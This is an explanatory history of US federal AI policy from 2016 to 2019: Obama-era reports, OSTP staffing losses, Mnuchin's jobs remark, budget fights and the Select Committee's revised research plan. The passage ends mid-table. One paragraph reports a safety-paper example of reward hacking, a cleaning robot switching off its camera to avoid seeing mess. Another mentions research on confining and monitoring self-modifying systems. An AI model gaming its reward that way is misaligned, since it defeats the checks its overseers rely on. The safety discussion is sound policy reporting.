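# What happened to the Obama administration's AI policy work under Trump, 2017 to 2019

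## What the Obama administration had set up by January 2017

In 2016, Barack Obama's last full year as president, the White House began working on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. It set up a committee from across the government, held five public events, asked the public for comments and published three reports, one each on policy, research and jobs. Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2017. His administration let parts of this work lapse and later revived or rebuilt others, and in February 2019 he signed an executive order launching his own federal AI strategy. How much of the earlier work survived depends on what it included and how firmly it had been established.

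### The offices and their powers

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and technology, including the research budget. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body through which federal agencies coordinate their research. President Bill Clinton created the council by executive order in 1993. Cabinet secretaries rarely attend, and agency staff do the work in committees and subcommittees. The council has no appropriation of its own, so it relies on the agencies for money and people.

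The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates federal computing research and carries out parts of a 1991 law on high-performance computing. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget and issues instructions to agencies, so it has more direct power over them than any advisory committee does.

A statute binds each president until Congress changes it, while an executive order lasts until a president revokes it. The bodies inside the NSTC are less secure than either, because they work under administrative charters that expire, and each administration rearranges them to suit its priorities. A White House report has even less force. Courts cannot enforce its recommendations, and no money comes with them unless Congress appropriates some. Trump could therefore end nearly all of the 2016 AI work by doing nothing. He could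 not abolish OSTP without Congress, though he could leave its jobs empty.

### The subcommittee

The administration announced the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee) on May 3, 2016. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software derives its rules from data. The White House, in *NSTC Committee on Technology*, listed the new group beside NITRD's own subcommittee under the council's technology committee. Michael Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides he prepared as the subcommittee's co-chair, gave the charter's dates as May 6, 2016 to July 31, 2017, so the group would expire six months into the next presidency unless someone renewed it. He listed seven functions:

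1. Advise the technology committee, the NSTC and the Executive Office of the President on federal AI efforts.
2. Coordinate the use of AI in the government's own operations.
3. Support and advise NITRD in coordinating federally funded research.
4. Help agencies work together on policy issues, research, testing, standards, education, training, privacy and public outreach.
5. Make sure that federal efforts to diversify the science and engineering workforce include AI.
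6. Publish, with NITRD, a strategic plan for unclassified AI research.
7. Report to federal officials on AI applications across the government and on AI development in the private sector.

Only the third and sixth concern research alone. The membership was just as broad, so the group could discuss unemployment or criminal sentencing as readily as computer science. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including Defense, the CIA, the National Science Foundation, Labor, Education, Justice and the Social Security Administration. Seven White House offices also had seats, including the Council of Economic Advisers, the National Economic Council and the Domestic Policy Council.

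The first co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, and Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. By the time Garris made his slides, after the last of the three reports had come out, his fellow co-chair was Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. The slides still marked OSTP as a co-chair but listed no person for it.

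Alongside the committee work, OSTP ran a public consultation. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentioned four planned workshops, on law and governance, AI for public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. An event at Stanford University brought the total to five. The events ran from May 24 to July 7, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. The request drew 161 responses, which OSTP published on September 6. Commenters largely agreed that broad rules for AI research or practice were inadvisable at that time, and preferred to adapt agencies' existing rules.

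### The policy report and its 23 recommendations

The subcommittee's own report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report has a cover letter dated October 12 and makes 23 recommendations, which fall into seven groups.

| Subject | Numbers | What the subcommittee recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Public good and data | 1–2 | Partnerships between AI researchers and social institutions; release of government data for training AI |
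| Government's own use | 3–4 | More capacity in key agencies; a network of AI practitioners across government |
| Regulation and transport | 5–9 | Technical experts in senior rule-making roles; staff exchanges; shared safety data; automated air traffic control; evolving rules for self-driving vehicles and drones |
| Watching progress | 10–12 | Monitoring of AI at home and abroad, with industry keeping the government informed |
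| Research, workforce and jobs | 13–15 | Priority for basic, long-term research; a study of the AI workforce; a further report on automation |
| Fairness and safety | 16–19 | Evidence that systems used in decisions about individuals work and are fair; similar checks on federal grants; ethics teaching; a mature field of safety engineering |
| International affairs and security | 20–23 | A strategy for international engagement; more cooperation abroad; joint planning for AI and cybersecurity; a single policy on autonomous weapons |

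Most of these recommendations were addressed to "agencies" or "the Government" in general, and some to schools, companies and professional societies that the White House did not control. Only number 15, which called for the automation report by the end of 2016, had a deadline. Three named the MLAI Subcommittee, which was to build the network of practitioners (number 4), watch for milestones in AI (number 10), and start the workforce study with NITRD and the council's education committee (number 14).

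Under the tenth recommendation, the most unusual, the subcommittee was to keep a list of AI milestones up to date, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. A milestone was an achievement that would signal a large jump in what AI can do, above all the approach of general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Researchers at the workshops gave officials three kinds of answers about what to look for. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured work, and suggested testing for this with a robot that could clean a house as well as a person. Others would look for one method that could do what had previously needed several. A third group pointed to specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to a new one.

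The subcommittee had reason to want ongoing monitoring of AI progress, because the National Science and Technology Council noted that progress might become harder for outsiders to follow. Academics and commercial laboratories did most basic AI research and published it, but competition might push the companies towards secrecy.

The council's technology committee concluded that the fear of machines improving themselves until people could no longer control them "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fear was justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The committee thought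 it prudent to give "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but said the possibility should not be the main driver of policy.

The argument holds only if work on current problems prepares a government for the larger ones, and the committee mostly asserted this without showing it. The argument also makes monitoring AI milestones more important than its place as tenth of 23 recommendations suggests, because the subcommittee's regular reports were how senior officials would find out if the experts had the date wrong.

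The report took safety seriously, however, and quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, on how a cleaning robot might go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera.

### The research plan

On June 15, 2016 the MLAI Subcommittee directed NITRD to write a plan for federally funded AI research. A task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, produced the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) in about four months. The government had spent roughly $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force was to point that spending at areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and it chose seven strategies:

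1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the needs of the AI research workforce.

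The Select Committee on AI, which the Trump White House set up in 2018, kept all seven items on the list in its 2019 revision and added an eighth.

The fourth strategy started from the principle that people should be assured that a system will operate safely, "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner", before it is widely used. The task force wanted research on making systems explainable and trustworthy, on securing them against attack, and on verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that it does what its users need. The strategy also covered long-term safety and value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers and users actually have. The task force considered systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and called for work on monitoring whether they keep to their designers'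 goals, on confining them during evaluation, and on methods by which a system could learn what people value. This was consistent with the policy report, since research was the only response to long-term risk that the technology committee had endorsed.

The plan closed by recommending that agencies develop a framework for carrying out its first six strategies and that someone study how to sustain a healthy AI research workforce. It specified no funding for either. In a footnote, the task force acknowledged that NITRD had no working group devoted to coordinating AI research, so there was no obvious body to carry out the plan.

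### The automation report

The subcommittee had left economic questions to a separate White House team. That team's report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared on December 20, eleven days before its deadline and six weeks after Trump's election.

Its best-known estimate is that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two. The two ends of the range come from studies that counted different things. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace, then extended the answers to the whole economy. They counted every job in a replaceable occupation and got 47 percent for the United States. Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) objected that machines take over tasks, and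 that most occupations combine tasks that can be automated with tasks that can't. They counted only the jobs that automation could displace completely, and got 9 percent.

White House economists estimated that self-driving vehicles put between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs at risk across the driving occupations they examined. They considered 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs at risk, but only 30 to 40 percent of school-bus driving jobs, because school-bus drivers also look after children.

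The 9 and 47 percent estimates don't account for new jobs that automation might create, so they aren't forecasts of unemployment. The Executive Office of the President also pointed out that closing or shrinking businesses already eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. Its staff worried more about which workers automation would hurt. OECD researchers estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more.

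In response, the staff proposed investing in AI, educating and training people for new jobs, and supporting workers through the change. They wanted to make two years of community college free. They calculated that raising job-training funding from about $3 billion to $18 billion would pay to retrain another 2.5 million people a year. For those who lost work, they proposed 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state, with up to 52 more where unemployment was high, and wage insurance that would replace up to half the pay lost by people who had to take a lower-paying job. They also supported a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital. They argued against replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income because that would mean giving up on keeping people in work.

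Most of these proposals were already part of the Obama administration's economic program, and the report acknowledged that most would be important even without AI. This made it the most vulnerable of the three reports to a change of administration. A new administration could accept the research plan without changing its views on anything else, but the automation report took positions on unions and capital gains taxes that a Republican White House was very unlikely to share. Many of its proposals also required action by Congress.

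### What was unfinished on January 20, 2017

The research plan, the only document the subcommittee's charter required, came out alongside the policy report in October. The White House delivered the automation report in the 100 days between the policy report's cover letter and the inauguration. Most of the remaining work had barely begun or had no end point. Watching for milestones and reporting on them, for example, would continue only as long as people kept doing it.

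Other work was simply unfinished. In October officials were still discussing a government-wide policy on autonomous weapons. In slides made after the December report, Garris still listed carrying out the research plan's recommendations as work for the subcommittee. There was also no coordination group for AI research. NITRD says that OSTP and the Select Committee approved one on June 27, 2018, almost two years after the task force had noted the gap.

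The closest thing to a handover text among the published documents is the final page of the automation report. The Executive Office of the President wrote there that the economic effects of AI were "a significant policy challenge for the next Administration and its successors" and left the new policy questions to future administrations, Congress, companies and the public. The page doesn't list pending decisions or name an official to take them over. Staff provided some continuity. Felten's post was in the White House, where a new president brings in his own staff, but Garris worked at a Commerce Department laboratory and Parker at the National Science Foundation, and agencies like these keep most of their scientists when the president changes.

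## From the inauguration to April 2018: lost staff, proposed cuts and the Mnuchin remark

### Who was left at OSTP

OSTP grew to 135 people under Obama. By the end of June 2017 it had 35, Randy Showstack reported in Eos, a news magazine for earth scientists. The last members of its science division had left by then. The chief technology officer's staff, which had included Felten, shrank faster, from 24 people before the election to one at the end of March, according to *Trump Leaves Science Jobs Vacant, Troubling Critics* (Kang and Shear, 2017).

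The fall looks steeper than it was, because many of the 135 were on temporary loan from other agencies. An administration official told Marshall (2017), in *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office*, that most of the decline came from people returning to their home agencies, not from layoffs. Their expertise therefore left the White House but stayed in the government. Some turnover is normal when the president changes, but rebuilding this slowly was less so. The July 31 roster had only 38 names, and the official expected the office to settle at around 60. AI had been a new initiative in 2016, and John Holdren, who had run OSTP for Obama, told Marshall that 50 or 60 people could perform the office's basic functions if the top jobs were filled but couldn't take on new initiatives.

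The top jobs weren't filled. Ted Wackler, a career civil servant, was acting director, and OSTP had no permanent director until January 2019, when the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took over. George W. Bush's first director had started in October of Bush's first year, and Holdren in March of Obama's. A scientist who left OSTP in 2017 told Showstack that managers had advised the staff to keep everything going until a director arrived to set priorities.

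By the end of March, Trump had hired only one technology or science adviser, Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer. Kratsios had been a Wall Street analyst and then chief of staff at an investment fund run by Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who supported Trump's campaign. He became the public face of OSTP, and in February 2018 the *New York Times* article *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (Metz, 2018) described him as the person running it.

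### Mnuchin on AI and jobs

The administration's best-known early statement on AI came from Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, in a public interview with Mike Allen of the news site Axios on March 24, 2017. Allen asked him how AI would affect the workforce. According to Gizmodo's (2017) transcript, Mnuchin replied that AI taking over American jobs was so far away that it was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen suggested it might be seven years away, Mnuchin said, "I think it's 50 to 100 more years".

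Reporters quoted the remark slightly differently. Boyle (2017) has "50 or 100", which changes little, but the pronoun matters more. Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017) has "our radar screen", and Nextgov's *Trump's Treasury Secretary Says One of the Top Threats to US Jobs* used that version and treated the remark as a sign of the administration's priorities. Most accounts, including Gizmodo's and Boyle's, have "my", so Mnuchin was probably giving his own opinion.

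Three days later, Lawrence Summers, Treasury secretary under Clinton, compared the remark to climate change denial and creationism (Summers 2017). He accepted that economists could argue about whether technology creates as many jobs as it destroys, but he objected to Mnuchin's timeline because self-driving vehicles would affect millions of jobs within 15 years "even on conservative projections". The Obama White House had published similar estimates in its automation report three months earlier.

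Mnuchin also had defenders. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, pointed out that he had been answering a question about AI and had discussed automation separately. AIER thought he was right if he meant AI's effect on the total demand for labor. Murray (2017) watched the video and concluded in *Give Mnuchin a Break* that Mnuchin meant general, human-like intelligence, which many experts then thought was at least 50 years away.

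The rest of the interview supports Murray's reading. In *Treasury secretary 'not at all' worried about robots taking jobs*, Robertson quotes Mnuchin as saying that self-driving cars weren't AI but "real technology we have today", very different from "R2-D2 taking over your job". With AI defined that narrowly, his forecast was close to that of Obama's technology committee, which had also put general AI decades away. But Mnuchin also said he was "not at all" worried about robots displacing workers, and that the country should invest in training and education. His lack of concern therefore covered existing technology too, so a narrow definition of AI doesn't answer Summers on that point.

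He qualified the remark two months later, at a House Ways and Means Committee hearing on May 24. Representative Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington State, cited a projection that automation would eliminate 1.75 million driving jobs in 15 years and asked whether the budget should allow for more job training. Mnuchin replied that he had meant something like R2-D2, that robotics had already arrived and that "our workers do need to be prepared" (House Ways and Means Committee, 2017). Axios reported that he was walking back his statement, but he had made the same distinction in March and didn't withdraw the figure of 50 to 100 years. He also didn't say what the budget would do to prepare workers.

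Evidence from late 2026 counts against the forecast, although AI has eliminated fewer jobs than many people feared. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The count leaves out vacancies that employers never fill, and it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and the estimate isn't directly comparable to a count of layoffs.

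For scale, American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, about 1 percent of payrolls. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) found that AI has affected workers more through weak hiring than through layoffs, and Goldman expects AI to displace more people after 2027. So AI's measured effect on American jobs is still small. But Mnuchin's forecast was about timing, and fifty years from 2017 would be 2067, while companies were attributing layoffs to AI by 2023.

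### The 2018 budget request

The day before Mnuchin's hearing, the administration published its full budget request for fiscal 2018, the year beginning October 1, 2017. It proposed $6.65 billion for the National Science Foundation, 11 percent less than the $7.47 billion Congress provided for 2017. Adjusted for inflation, that would have been the foundation's smallest budget since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's FY2018 Budget Request for the National Science Foundation*. The foundation expected to award 800 fewer research grants than in 2016.

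Computing research would have lost about the same share of its funding as the rest. The request cut the foundation's computing directorate by 10.3 percent, from $935 million to $839 million, according to the Computing Research Association's *President's Budget Request Round-Up*. The association said the foundation provided 83 percent of the funding for basic research in information technology. The request also reduced the research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology from $690 million to $600 million. These were the home agencies of Parker and Garris, so they were two of the places where the 2016 work could most easily have continued.

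The request cut science broadly, so these figures don't show a decision against AI in particular. Holdren blamed the cuts on the empty offices at OSTP, which normally helps OMB with the research budget. Congress ignored the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation and gave it about $7.77 billion in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2018, roughly 4 percent more than the year before. The request is still evidence of the administration's priorities in its first months.

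### Whether Trump was the first to name AI a priority

The administration began to pay more attention to AI in the second half of 2017. On August 17 Mick Mulvaney, the director of OMB, and Kratsios sent agencies a memorandum titled *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios 2017). They listed machine learning and autonomous systems among the technologies that might do most for the economy, alongside gene editing, quantum computing and others. They told agencies to concentrate on basic research in these areas and leave later stages to industry, much as the 2016 research plan had. Policy experts complained to Eos that the White House's earlier budget proposals didn't reflect the memorandum's goals.

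The National Security Strategy, which followed in December, included AI among the emerging technologies critical to growth and security, and accused China of using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty. The strategy relied heavily on private companies for research. C4ISRNET, a defense technology publication, noted that the administration's plans for advancing AI remained unclear. The fiscal 2019 budget request, published in February 2018, also discussed AI in its chapter on research.

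A White House fact sheet of May 2018 called that request the first in history to make AI, along with autonomous and unmanned systems, an official research priority. The older budget documents are consistent with this. The Obama administration's *Multi-Agency Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2017 Budget* (Holdren, 2015) named robotics, "Big Data" and high-performance computing, but not AI. The chapter *Research and Development* in Obama's 2017 budget proposed $200 million for safety research on autonomous vehicles, but its passage on computing didn't mention AI.

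The White House later made a broader claim in its annual report *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), which credits Trump as the first president to name AI a research priority "in 2017". But the August 2017 memorandum doesn't use the words "artificial intelligence". They first appeared in the administration's yearly priorities in July 2018 (White House, 2018). The 2017 date is correct if machine learning counts as AI, or if the security strategy counts as a statement of research priorities. But by a standard that loose, Obama's spending on robotics and autonomous vehicles might also count. Both claims also omit the 2016 research plan, which came out 16 months before the fiscal 2019 request. At most, Trump was the first president to put the term in a particular kind of budget document.

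### How much the government was spending

The claims about money are harder to check. The Trump administration told Metz that the government spent $3 billion on AI research in 2017, nearly three times the Obama administration's unclassified total of $1.1 billion for 2015. But it also said the two figures weren't comparable, because it wasn't certain how Obama's staff had calculated theirs.

The May 2018 fact sheet gives a more modest figure, growth of over 40 percent since 2015 in unclassified research on "AI and related technologies." If the starting point was $1.1 billion, 40 percent growth would bring the total to only about $1.5 billion, half the figure the administration had given Metz. The $3 billion must therefore cover something more, perhaps classified work or a wider set of technologies, but neither source explains what.

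Outsiders couldn't settle this because they had no series of figures. NITRD's *Supplement to the President's Budget* (2017) broke federal computing research down by program area, and NITRD first published agencies' AI spending in 2019, as Federal Budget IQ (2019) noted. The 40 percent figure suggests that AI research hadn't collapsed while OSTP was nearly empty. It is weak evidence about Trump's policies, because the period starts under Obama and Congress didn't finish the first full-year budget of Trump's presidency until March 2018. Any growth up to the end of fiscal 2017 came from budgets that Obama requested and Congress changed and passed.

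### Whether the MLAI Subcommittee lapsed

The MLAI Subcommittee's charter expired on July 31, 2017. Four days earlier, Showstack had quoted an unnamed administration official as saying that the NSTC had reauthorized "most, if not all" of its working groups. The official didn't mention AI, and the wording leaves room for exceptions.

Better evidence comes from February 2018, when Metz reported that Kratsios was meeting with a committee, set up under Obama, that coordinated AI policy across the government. This was almost certainly the MLAI Subcommittee, so a group of officials was meeting at least six months after the charter's end date. Later in 2018, a White House document described the subcommittee as "existing", while a NITRD notice described it as "recently reconstituted". Both descriptions can be true, since officials might have renewed the charter on time and changed the membership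 in 2018, or let it expire, kept meeting informally and written a new one later.

The subcommittee most likely survived in some form, possibly with a gap in its formal authority. A dated, renewed charter would settle the question, but none of these statements provides one. It is also unknown how often the group met in its first year under Trump, who led it, and whether it ever sent senior officials its reports on AI milestones. It could have kept meeting but dropped its most demanding work.

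### China's plan and the charge of silence

In July 2017, the month the charter ran out, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Metz found it remarkably similar to the Obama reports. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, more trained researchers, recruitment from abroad and wider sharing of data. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, who helped translate the plan, told him that the American documents had apparently prompted it. One Chinese state had promised $5 billion for AI, and Beijing's city government had committed $2 billion to a development park.

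American researchers and former officials told Metz that the White House had done little with its own reports in the meantime. Jack Clark, who led policy work at the AI laboratory OpenAI, said the government might have many good small initiatives but had no "central national strategy". Thomas Kalil, a senior OSTP official under Obama, said the proposed research cuts were "precisely the wrong direction".

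Kratsios rejected the criticism. He said that AI had been a priority "since Day 1", that many of his staff were working on it, and that "the front line of A.I. policy is at the agencies", with the White House as "a convener and a coordinator". This is a fair description of the American system, in which agencies pay for the research and write the rules. The headline's "silent" was also too strong, since the administration had just included AI in its security strategy and its budget request.

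But the critics were asking for the coordination that Kratsios said was the White House's job. OSTP was trying to do that job without a director and with a fraction of its former staff, and the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of some of the agencies he was relying on. By the end of April 2018, the administration still hadn't published an AI strategy of its own.

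## The May 2018 summit, the Select Committee and the revised research plan

The White House took up AI more openly on May 10, 2018, when it held a summit called Artificial Intelligence for American Industry. Kratsios announced a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at the summit, and the committee later revised the 2016 research plan.

### Who attended and what they discussed

More than 100 people attended the May 2018 summit, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). They were senior officials, university researchers, heads of corporate research laboratories and executives whose companies were adopting AI. The officials represented the White House, the National Science Foundation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and eight departments, including Labor and Treasury.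 The summary doesn't mention any unions, consumer groups or civil liberties organizations.

Some breakout sessions dealt with research, the workforce and regulatory barriers. Others each brought together people from one industry: food and agriculture, energy and manufacturing, finance, healthcare, or transportation and logistics.

The official takeaways follow the same outline. Participants sought stronger research partnerships between government, companies and universities. OSTP accepted that many occupations would "significantly change or become obsolete", and participants discussed science education, apprenticeships and retraining. According to the takeaways, heavy regulation pushes innovation overseas. Participants also wanted research cooperation with allies and more public awareness of how AI could help people. In the industry sessions, companies described how they were using AI.

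The Obama administration's 2016 events included one on law and governance and another on safety and control. The 2018 summit had a session on removing rules but none on safety, and its takeaways don't mention safety, fairness or privacy.

### Kratsios on jobs, regulation and foreign commitments

In his speech, Kratsios broke with Mnuchin, who had dismissed AI job losses a year earlier. FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying, "To a certain degree job displacement is inevitable." He added that the government couldn't sit idle and hope the market would sort it out.

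His diagnosis was close to that of Obama's automation report, but his remedies were narrower. He pointed to apprenticeships, rural broadband for online courses, and a proposal to let workers use Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, for short retraining programs. He also cited at least $200 million a year in grants for science and computing education, to which companies had added $300 million. He offered nothing comparable to the report's proposals on unemployment benefits and wage insurance for people who had already lost their jobs.

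On regulation, he argued that AI was in its infancy, that most of its benefits and problems were still unknown, and that "command-control policies" could never keep up with it. He warned that barriers at home would only move the work abroad. He said drones were delivering medicine in Rwanda while American rules banned such deliveries in Raleigh. The administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts", he said, and nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off.

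The argument is weaker than it sounds, because if most of the problems are unknown, nobody can be confident that they are imaginary. Governments later regulated aircraft, electricity and telephones, so the historical examples support delaying regulation but don't show for how long. Federal regulators were also already dealing with AI. A month before the summit, the Food and Drug Administration had approved the first AI device for medical diagnosis, which detects an eye disease caused by diabetes, and the White House fact sheet for the summit listed the approval as an achievement.

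Like Kratsios, most people who responded to OSTP in 2016 opposed broad AI rules. The 2016 policy report took the same position but also made recommendations on fairness, safety engineering and monitoring, and Kratsios's speech offered little to replace those recommendations.

Kratsios also refused "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios", without saying which scenarios or commitments he meant. In the same speech he took credit for leading the American delegation to a G7 meeting that had endorsed AI research and public trust in AI, so he was not against all international statements. Obama's technology committee had also declined to let such fears drive policy, but it had wanted officials to watch AI's progress, which Kratsios didn't mention.

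He did want the government to do more to support research. He promised larger budget requests and suggested giving researchers more access to national laboratories and federal data, which the 2016 policy report had also recommended. He said that the government had spent "billions" on unclassified AI research in 2017. That claim is as hard to reconcile with the White House's own fact sheet as the earlier $3 billion figure.

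### The Select Committee's charter

The National Science and Technology Council set up the Select Committee to make federal AI research more effective and productive. The charter also covers "significant national and international policy matters" that involve several agencies. It lists five functions:

1. Help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research and communicate about it.
2. Advise the NSTC on priorities across agencies, including research critical to national security.
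3. Encourage agency programs and partnerships with universities and companies that promote competitiveness, growth and jobs.
4. Find ways to improve federal data sets and to give outside researchers more access to federal data and computers.
5. Coordinate with other NSTC committees and help interagency groups get their documents cleared.

The three co-chairs were Kratsios, France Córdova of the National Science Foundation and Steven Walker of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. The other named members were the undersecretaries responsible for standards at Commerce, research at Defense and science at Energy, and the director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research office. The National Security Council, OMB and the federal chief information officer's office also had seats, and the co-chairs could add other agencies. The charter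 was to expire on December 31, 2020.

The table compares the charter with the functions and membership that Garris listed for the MLAI Subcommittee.

| Subject | MLAI Subcommittee, 2016 | Select Committee, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research coordination | Support and advise NITRD | Coordinate agencies and recommend priorities | Kept, with more authority |
| National security research | Not listed | Identify priority areas | Added |
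| Data and computing | Not listed | Better data sets, wider access | Added |
| Partnerships and competitiveness | Not listed | Encourage both | Added |
| Standards, education, training, privacy, outreach | Help agencies work together | Only a "technical, national AI workforce", under purpose | Mostly left out |
| Workforce diversity | Include AI in federal efforts | Not listed | Left out |
| Government's own use of AI | Coordinate it | Not listed | Left out |
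| Reports on AI in government and industry | Provide them to officials | Not listed | Left out |
| Members | Many departments, including Labor, Education and Justice; White House economic and domestic policy staff | Senior research officials; White House science, budget, technology and security staff | Fewer fields, higher rank |

The new committee had more power than the old subcommittee because its members ran research agencies or supervised them. However, it was much less suited to questions about workers, schools or courts. Its mandate over "policy matters" was broad enough to include those questions, but the departments responsible for them had no guaranteed seat.

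The comparison is less damning because the administration kept the MLAI Subcommittee under the Select Committee instead of replacing it, so the missing functions could continue there.

### The chain of command from June 2018

The Select Committee met for the first time in June. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* reported that the committee had established two subcommittees, one for machine learning and AI and one under NITRD. Both already existed, but the way they fitted together was new, as was a working group for AI research.

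The Select Committee sets the direction and assigns work. The MLAI Subcommittee carries it out, maintains the research plan and deals with policy issues. The working group below it brings together program managers and technical experts to coordinate research and report how much the agencies spend on AI. It answers to both the MLAI Subcommittee and NITRD's own subcommittee. The group is one of the clearest cases of the Trump administration finishing work the Obama administration had left undone. The 2016 task force had suggested that NITRD consider forming such a group, and NITRD described the group's approval as carrying out that recommendation.

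The MLAI Subcommittee's leadership also moved towards research. Its co-chairs had come from OSTP, Commerce and the State Department, but in June 2018 they came from OSTP, the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Energy Department's science office. A 2019 summary of its duties lists research, testing, standards, education, implementation and outreach. Garris's earlier list also included training and privacy, but their absence from a summary is weak evidence that officials had dropped either subject.

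In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council still described the subcommittee as monitoring the state of the art in AI "to watch for the arrival of important technology milestones", but there seems to have been no public report on them. The closest document, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, covers the progress of federal research programs, not how close AI has come to general intelligence. The 2016 policy report had asked the subcommittee only to consider informing the public, so it had not committed to publishing anything. It may have reported privately to senior officials, but without published findings, outsiders can't tell whether it did the monitoring.

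### The complaint about public input

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, objected early to the closed process. In May, it wrote in *White House Establishes AI Advisory Committee* that it was unclear whether the committee would consider the public's views. On July 4, six organizations and more than 80 individuals sent OSTP a letter criticizing the summit, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Groups Not Happy With White House AI Summit, Want RFI*. EPIC and the American Association for the Advancement of Science led the effort. Grande (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy Needs Public Input, Gov't Told* that the signers argued closed policymaking had ignored privacy, accountability and fairness. They wanted OSTP to invite public comments on national AI policy, and a notice from ACM SIGAI, a computing society's AI group, cited OSTP's 2016 request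 for comments as the precedent.

EPIC then obtained emails about the committee through a freedom of information request. In one, Kratsios wrote that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia". EPIC (2018) complained that he hadn't mentioned the public's absence and that the committee had held its inaugural meeting in secret in May. OSTP dates the committee's first meeting to June. "Secret" is also too strong for the May summit, since OSTP published a summary of it with the text of Kratsios's speech. But the summary supports EPIC's main complaint, that the public was absent.

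On September 26, the government asked for comments. EPIC (2018) presented this as a result of its petition and described it as a request for views on "US policy for artificial intelligence". The request did come after the petition, but the administration had decided in August to revise the research plan and may have intended to consult people anyway.

The request was narrower than EPIC described. NITRD's *Federal Register Notice* (2018) asked only whether and how the 2016 research plan should be revised. People had 30 days and up to ten pages to respond, which was at least as generous as the roughly 25 days and 2,000 words OSTP had allowed in 2016. But the subject was much narrower than in 2016, and NITRD posted 46 submissions, compared with 161 that year. Most came from companies, universities and professional societies. OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA responded, but EPIC was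 the only privacy group on the list.

One respondent, Joshua New (2018) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the research plan was valuable "in the absence of a broader national AI strategy".

The request therefore only partly addressed EPIC's complaint. The public could comment on research, and the government published the comments, which had some effect on the final plan. But the signers had asked for a say in national policy and in the work of the Select Committee. The revised plan was "by design" confined to research and recommended no regulation or other policy, so most of what EPIC wanted to discuss was outside its scope. EPIC had also urged the government to adopt the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which the plan doesn't mention.

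### From the November meeting to the 2019 plan

The Select Committee discussed a summary of the comments at its second meeting, on November 30. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), the committee assigned the drafting to the MLAI Subcommittee and the new working group. It also asked them for a way to track whether agencies carried out the plan, something the 2016 plan had lacked.

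The committee published the revised plan on June 21, 2019, and kept all seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council reported that several respondents had reaffirmed each one and that nobody had asked to remove any. The revised plan described the earlier work as "prescient" and kept the 2016 text of each strategy, with minor edits, below a shaded box of new material.

| Strategy | What the writers added in 2019 |
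|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Continued work on machine learning, and on other approaches such as common-sense reasoning |
| 2. People working with AI | More attention to the future of work and to systems that can explain themselves |
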